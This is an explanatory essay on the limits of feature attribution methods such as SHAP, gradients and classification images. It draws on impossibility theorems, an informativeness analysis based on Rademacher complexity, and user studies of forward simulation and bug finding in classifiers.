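Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to be 1 in both models. But raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 increases the straight model's output to 1.1 and reduces the peaked model's to 0.8. If $x$ is income, an applicant who took the attribution as a reason to earn more would get a higher score from the straight model but a lower one from the peaked model.

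*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) derives a general result by treating the use of an explanation as a hypothesis test. The user starts with two hypotheses, for example that a small increase in a feature raises the output or that it lowers it, and picks one after seeing the attributions. The result concerns how often the user is right under each hypothesis, in the worst case over all the models the user considers possible.

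The straight and peaked models have the same attribution, so a user who sees only the attribution must answer "lowers" with the same probability $q$ for both. The user is then right with probability $1-q$ for the straight model and $q$ for the peaked one. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the attribution and tossed a coin. By the theorem, no way of reading the attributions can guarantee a better result than guessing if the method is complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are, and the class of possible models is moderately rich.

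The construction needs two conditions. First, the class must contain models that behave differently near the input and can be adjusted elsewhere to compensate. Neural networks easily meet this condition, and a small ReLU network can compute the peaked model exactly. Second, the attributions must depend on the model's behaviour outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as they do when the baseline lies outside it. If the user only wanted to know the difference in output between the baseline and the input, a complete method would give it exactly.

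The example extends to many features. Someone could add to the model, for each feature, a function of that feature alone that is zero near the input but not at the baseline. SHAP and Integrated Gradients credit each added function entirely to its own feature, and because both methods are linear, these credits add to the original attributions. They could therefore give every feature any attribution, including zero, without changing what the model does near the input.

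Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to recourse (finding a change that would improve a person's outcome) and to detecting spurious features. A spurious feature could have an attribution of zero even though a small change to it would alter the classifier's score.

### Asking the model directly

Their alternative is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model repeatedly. Two queries, one with the current income and one with the higher income, are enough to show the applicant how a particular raise would change the score. If the size of the raise is uncertain, a few more queries would show where the score goes up and where it goes down.

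Several features may change together, for example if a new job alters the applicant's income, address and length of employment. One can then sample plausible changes at random and count how many raise the score. With 100 samples, the proportion is accurate to within about 10 percentage points in 95% of cases, and with 400 to within about 5. These margins hold for any model and any number of features.

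Bilodeau and colleagues followed their theory with experiments on eight datasets. They conclude that once the task is defined, simply evaluating the model repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. This makes sense because these evaluations directly measure what the user wants to know.

Reverse correlation also queries the model, but it usually keeps only an average. Suppose an experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the peaked model at $x = 0.75$. Any change to the feature lowers the output, but the slope is 2 on one side and −2 on the other, so the average slope is zero and the feature appears not to matter. A plot of the individual outputs against the noise would show the peak, so the probes and responses are worth storing.

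Targeted queries can only test features that somebody has already thought of. Nobody would have asked how removing the copyright notice affects the "horse" score before seeing that the notice was there. A white-noise experiment doesn't require anyone to name a feature in advance, though it takes many more trials. The two approaches work well together because a classification image or a saliency map can suggest a feature, and a few hundred targeted queries can then establish what changing it does.

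### Are real models as awkward as the peaked one?

A defender of attribution can reply that the theorem concerns the worst model in a rich class, and that trained models may be much better behaved because nobody trains them to defeat SHAP. If a model's output rises or falls steadily with income from the baseline to the applicant's income, the sign of the attribution gives the right direction. An applicant who earns more than the baseline and has a positive attribution would then gain from earning more. The peaked model misleads because its output changes direction between the two incomes. The theorem would still be true if only one trained model in ten did that, and the user would then be right nine times out of ten.

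Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves open how trained models behave, which is why the experiments matter. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) addresses a related dispute about other counterexamples to SHAP. It grants that critics could fault the classifiers in earlier work, which might have been picked from a small number of awkward cases, but argues that the failures are widespread, even among functions whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate.

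Some practitioners think the standard is too high. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* uses the term "explainability perfectionism" for the view that people shouldn't rely on a method until what it measures is perfectly defined. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that an attribution can fail completeness and still rank features usefully. This is compatible with the theorem, which shows only that completeness and linearity don't guarantee a right answer.

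The reply is fair, but anyone who wants to rely on SHAP for advice about loans still needs evidence that it gets the direction of a feature's effect right for models like the bank's. The obvious test is to change the features and query the model, but for any particular applicant those queries already show the effect of the change.

### How many models does an explanation rule out?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, start from what the user already knows. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of models that the user considers possible. The user learns the output $f(x_0)$ for one input, which leaves only the models that agree with it, and then sees the explanation $E(f, x_0)$, which leaves a smaller set:

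$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal F : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal F_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0)\}$$

It isn't enough for the explanation to rule out a few models, because those that remain may still be able to do almost anything. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if it reduces the set's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the set can fit random labels:

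$$R_n(\mathcal F) = \mathbb E\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal F} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

To compute the complexity of a set of models, we draw $n$ random inputs $x_i$ and toss a coin to give each one a label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. We then find the model in the set whose outputs match the labels best. The complexity is the average of this best match over many draws. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the complexity is 1 for a set that can fit any labels and 0 for a set with only one model.

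If the user knows that the model is a weighted sum plus a constant, the gradient is as informative as possible, because the output and the gradient at one input determine the whole model. But if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, the gradient is not informative. The proof starts with the model that fits the random labels best and changes it only in a tiny neighbourhood of $x_0$, so that its gradient at $x_0$ is the required one. If the neighbourhood is small enough, it contains none of the $n$ inputs, so the model fits the labels exactly as well as before.

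It doesn't even help to know that the model stays very close to a straight line, as the earlier rippled line does. A limit on the size of the gradient isn't enough either, because the gradient could still change abruptly. It becomes informative when there is also a limit $\beta$ on how fast it can change from place to place. In that case

$$\big|f(x) - f(x_0) - \nabla f(x_0)\cdot(x - x_0)\big| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert x - x_0\rVert^2$$

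With a slope of 1 and $\beta = 2$, raising a feature by 0.1 must raise the output by between 0.09 and 0.11. Raising it by 1 could raise the output by anything from 0 to 2, and with a larger increase the output could rise or fall. A ReLU network has no finite $\beta$, because its slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off.

Günther and colleagues found the same pattern for other explanations:

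| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | functions with limited gradient and curvature |
| SHAP values | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |
| Some input with a different label | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |
| The nearest input with a different label | | decision trees of any depth, all differentiable functions |

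Unlike the explanation in the row above it, the one in the last row covers a whole region, because every input closer than the nearest one with a different label must have the original label. In practice, programs search for a nearby input with a different label but can't guarantee that it is the nearest.

A gradient can also describe the model across a region if the developer attests that the gradient changes by no more than a stated amount within a stated distance. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is then informative for all differentiable functions with limited gradients. The peaked model's slope is −2 everywhere above 0.75, so its developer could truthfully attest that the slope at 1 also applies to any change smaller than 0.25. The applicant considering a raise of 0.1 would then know that the raise would lower the score.

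*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers how an outside auditor, or a group of users, could check explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations they have received and looking for inconsistencies. It proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes.

Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of single decisions, in their current form, are unsuitable for auditing and for high-risk uses under the European Union's AI Act. They anticipate the objection that such an explanation should only account for one decision, not help anyone reconstruct the model. They reply that explanation algorithms probe the model at other inputs, so an explanation necessarily limits how the model could behave there, and that explanations are hard to judge formally in isolation.

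But their standard is so demanding that even a direct query would count as uninformative. Learning the output at one more input doesn't prevent a sufficiently flexible model from fitting any labels on new inputs, as the third row of the table in effect shows. Yet two queries gave the applicant the answer they needed. An explanation that fails this test can still answer a narrow question, provided the user doesn't extend the answer to other inputs.

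### Do the theorems cover classification images?

Bilodeau and colleagues' result doesn't cover classification images, because it applies to complete methods, whose values add up to a difference between the classifier's scores. The values in a classification image cannot do this, because doubling all the scores doubles the difference but leaves the labels, and therefore the image, unchanged.

Reverse correlation also works on the example where the complete methods fail. If an experimenter adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input of 1 and relates the noise to the scores, the average slope is 1 for the straight model and about −1.98 for the peaked one.

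But it fails on other pairs of models. The functions $x + 0.1\sin(100x)$ and $x - 0.1\sin(100x)$ have slopes of 11 and −9 at zero. With noise of 0.05, their average slopes are both 1.0 and differ by less than 0.0001. An experimenter couldn't use these averages to tell the functions apart, even though a tiny change in the input from zero moves their outputs in opposite directions. As before, the average slope accurately predicts only the effects of much larger changes, such as 0.5.

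Günther and colleagues did not study classification images, but they expect many of their results to carry over to gradients smoothed over a small neighbourhood. The argument extends to classification images made with noise of any breadth. Given any classifier and a handful of new probes, one can change the labels in tiny regions around those probes to whatever one likes, and cancel the small effect on the average by changing labels elsewhere. The new classifier has the same classification image. The only exception is a classifier with a perfectly flat boundary, which leaves no room to compensate. So without further assumptions about the classifier, a classification image is normally uninformative by their definition.

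That sounds like the verdict on the gradient, but the practical consequences are quite different. Suppose the noise is white and Gaussian, and half the probes get the answer "yes". For any direction $u$ of length 1, the classification image $C$ then satisfies

$$u \cdot C = 4\,\mathbb E[(u \cdot n)\, r]$$

where $r$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". This is largest when the classifier answers "yes" exactly when $u \cdot n$ is positive, which gives about $1.6\,\sigma$. No classification image can be longer than that (the length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values), and only a weighted sum with a threshold reaches the limit.

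The length therefore shows how well the template must predict the classifier. Each label that disagrees with the template shortens the classification image, and disagreements close to the template's own boundary shorten it least. Assuming the worst case, in which all the disagreements are there, gives the following guarantees for new probes of the same kind:

| Length, as a share of the maximum | Labels that the template must predict correctly |
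|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 99% | at least 92% |
| 90% | at least about 75% |
| 50% | at least 45%, which is no better than guessing |

These guarantees hold for every classifier with the given classification image, including the altered ones in the argument above. The two results don't conflict, because Rademacher complexity lets one choose a different classifier after seeing the probes, whereas a real classifier is fixed before the probes are drawn. A gradient at a single point has no comparable guarantee, because a classifier can have the required gradient there and do the opposite of what the gradient would predict everywhere outside a tiny neighbourhood.

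Random error makes an estimated classification image too long, by about 5% at 14 trials per pixel. It is safer to predict the labels of fresh probes and count the errors. *FastACI* similarly tested its maps on held-out trials.

An explanation that predicts the classifier's behaviour on fresh noise may still fail on real images. Borji and Lin's noise maps gave the correct label for only about a quarter of real test digits. The network itself was almost always right, so the maps must have predicted its labels only about a quarter of the time too, which is far too rarely to rely on.

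### Can people predict a classifier from its explanations?

An explanation that contains the right information must also be readable. Researchers test this with *forward simulation*, in which they show people explanations and ask them to predict the classifier's output.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, controlled exactly how correct the explanations were. They showed 200 people curves that a supposed AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve was a random walk of 200 points, with a 30-point-wide peak (class A) or valley (class B) added at a random place. The random walk also had peaks and valleys, so the added one was hard to find unaided. A heatmap marked the place, but people had to look at the curve there to see whether it was a peak or a valley.

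For one group, the heatmap covered the right place exactly. For the other three groups, Baer and colleagues shifted it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right place. Everyone did 20 practice trials with feedback and 20 test trials without.

| Overlap of heatmap and true feature | Predictions correct in the test | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
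| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give a score of 50%. The drop in scores between 100% and 85% overlap could be due to chance, but the drop between 85% and 70% was statistically significant. Below 70%, scores could not fall much further because they were already close to the guessing rate. Scores in the 55% group varied only slightly more than they would have if everyone had been guessing.

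The average score with perfect heatmaps was 69%, but 23 of the 51 people got at least 80% right and many of the others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could name the rule. Nine described something else, such as a trend, and two reported no pattern. Some people had evidently learned to use the heatmap without being able to say what the AI was doing, although such a rule is also hard to put into words.

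People were poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% in the group with 70% overlap and 37% in the group with 55% overlap. Such ratings are therefore weak evidence that an explanation has helped.

The design has an important advantage over studies with real classifiers, because the researchers knew the correct explanation and varied only the heatmap's faithfulness. But the errors of real attribution methods are not simple sideways shifts, so the results do not show that every map with a faithfulness score below 70% is useless. Every group also saw a heatmap, so the near-chance results could mean either that the poor heatmaps contained too little information or that they drew attention to the wrong place. Only a group without heatmaps could separate these possibilities. *VisionLogic* (2025)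 included such a control group. It also tested people on images alone, which is a stricter test of what they have learned about the model.

An earlier study by Julien Colin and colleagues, which *Sparks of Explainability* also describes, did include people who saw no explanation. It used three sets of images, with 240 people for each, divided into eight groups of 30. People saw five training examples, then predicted the classifier's output for seven new ones. One control group saw maps of whatever was visually conspicuous, made without reference to the classifier, and predicted its output less well than people who had seen no explanation. This makes the results of the randomisation tests more worrying, since a map that mostly traces the edges in a photograph may make people's predictions worse.

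Müller, Thoß and colleagues report in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* that real attribution maps in that study helped people detect a classifier's biases and infer its strategy, but not understand cases where it failed. Baer and colleagues note that the maps with better correctness scores were not clearly the ones that helped people most, and that for some images better-scoring maps tended to help less. The methods also differed in how cluttered their maps looked, which may partly explain this.

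Predicting a classifier's output is a different task from classifying the images oneself. Müller and colleagues cite two studies in which people classified images no more accurately with attribution maps than without them, whether the maps marked relevant or irrelevant areas. That isn't surprising when the whole image is visible, because people can recognise a dog without help. In their own experiments, Müller and colleagues showed people only the parts of an image that a method had selected. Grad-CAM's selections were easy to recognise for landscapes and indoor scenes but not for single objects, and the reverse was true of another method, XRAI. So a method that works well in a user study with one kind of image may be hard to interpret with another.

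### Finding and correcting a classifier's mistakes

For a developer, the more useful skill is to find out what is wrong with a classifier and how to repair it. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, gave 18 machine learning practitioners an hour each with a flawed classifier for ten bird species. The researchers had created the flaws through their choice of training pictures. For example, every training picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no picture of another species did, so the network learned to recognise the woodpecker by the cactus.

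The practitioners worked with SmoothGrad maps, written lists of the visual features associated with each species, a table of the network's errors and a search tool. They earned one point for finding a bug and a suitable correction, and half a point for the bug alone. About two thirds of them succeeded, with an average of 3.5 bugs and a maximum of seven. People with experience in computer vision generally found more, although three of them scored below two points because they didn't want to look for bugs in this way.

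The practitioners did not think to look for cases where the network gave the right label for the wrong reason until the researchers prompted them. A network that uses the cactus as a shortcut does this as long as the cactus is in the picture. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, too, people needed a warning before they rejected such a classifier. Some practitioners also misread the explanations and identified bugs that weren't there, because they saw what they expected to see.

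The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the SmoothGrad maps contributed. The table of errors and the search tool might have been enough to find many of the bugs. The practitioners proposed plausible corrections but did not retrain the network to test them.

None of these studies showed people a classification image. A new study could adapt the design of Colin and colleagues by giving one group classification images of the network, another group saliency maps and a third group nothing, then asking everyone to predict the network's labels. The test should include both noisy probes and ordinary photographs, because a classification image may predict the labels of the probes much better than those of the photographs. A fourth group could spend the same time sending the network inputs of their own choice, to see whether querying the network directly also works better for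 people.
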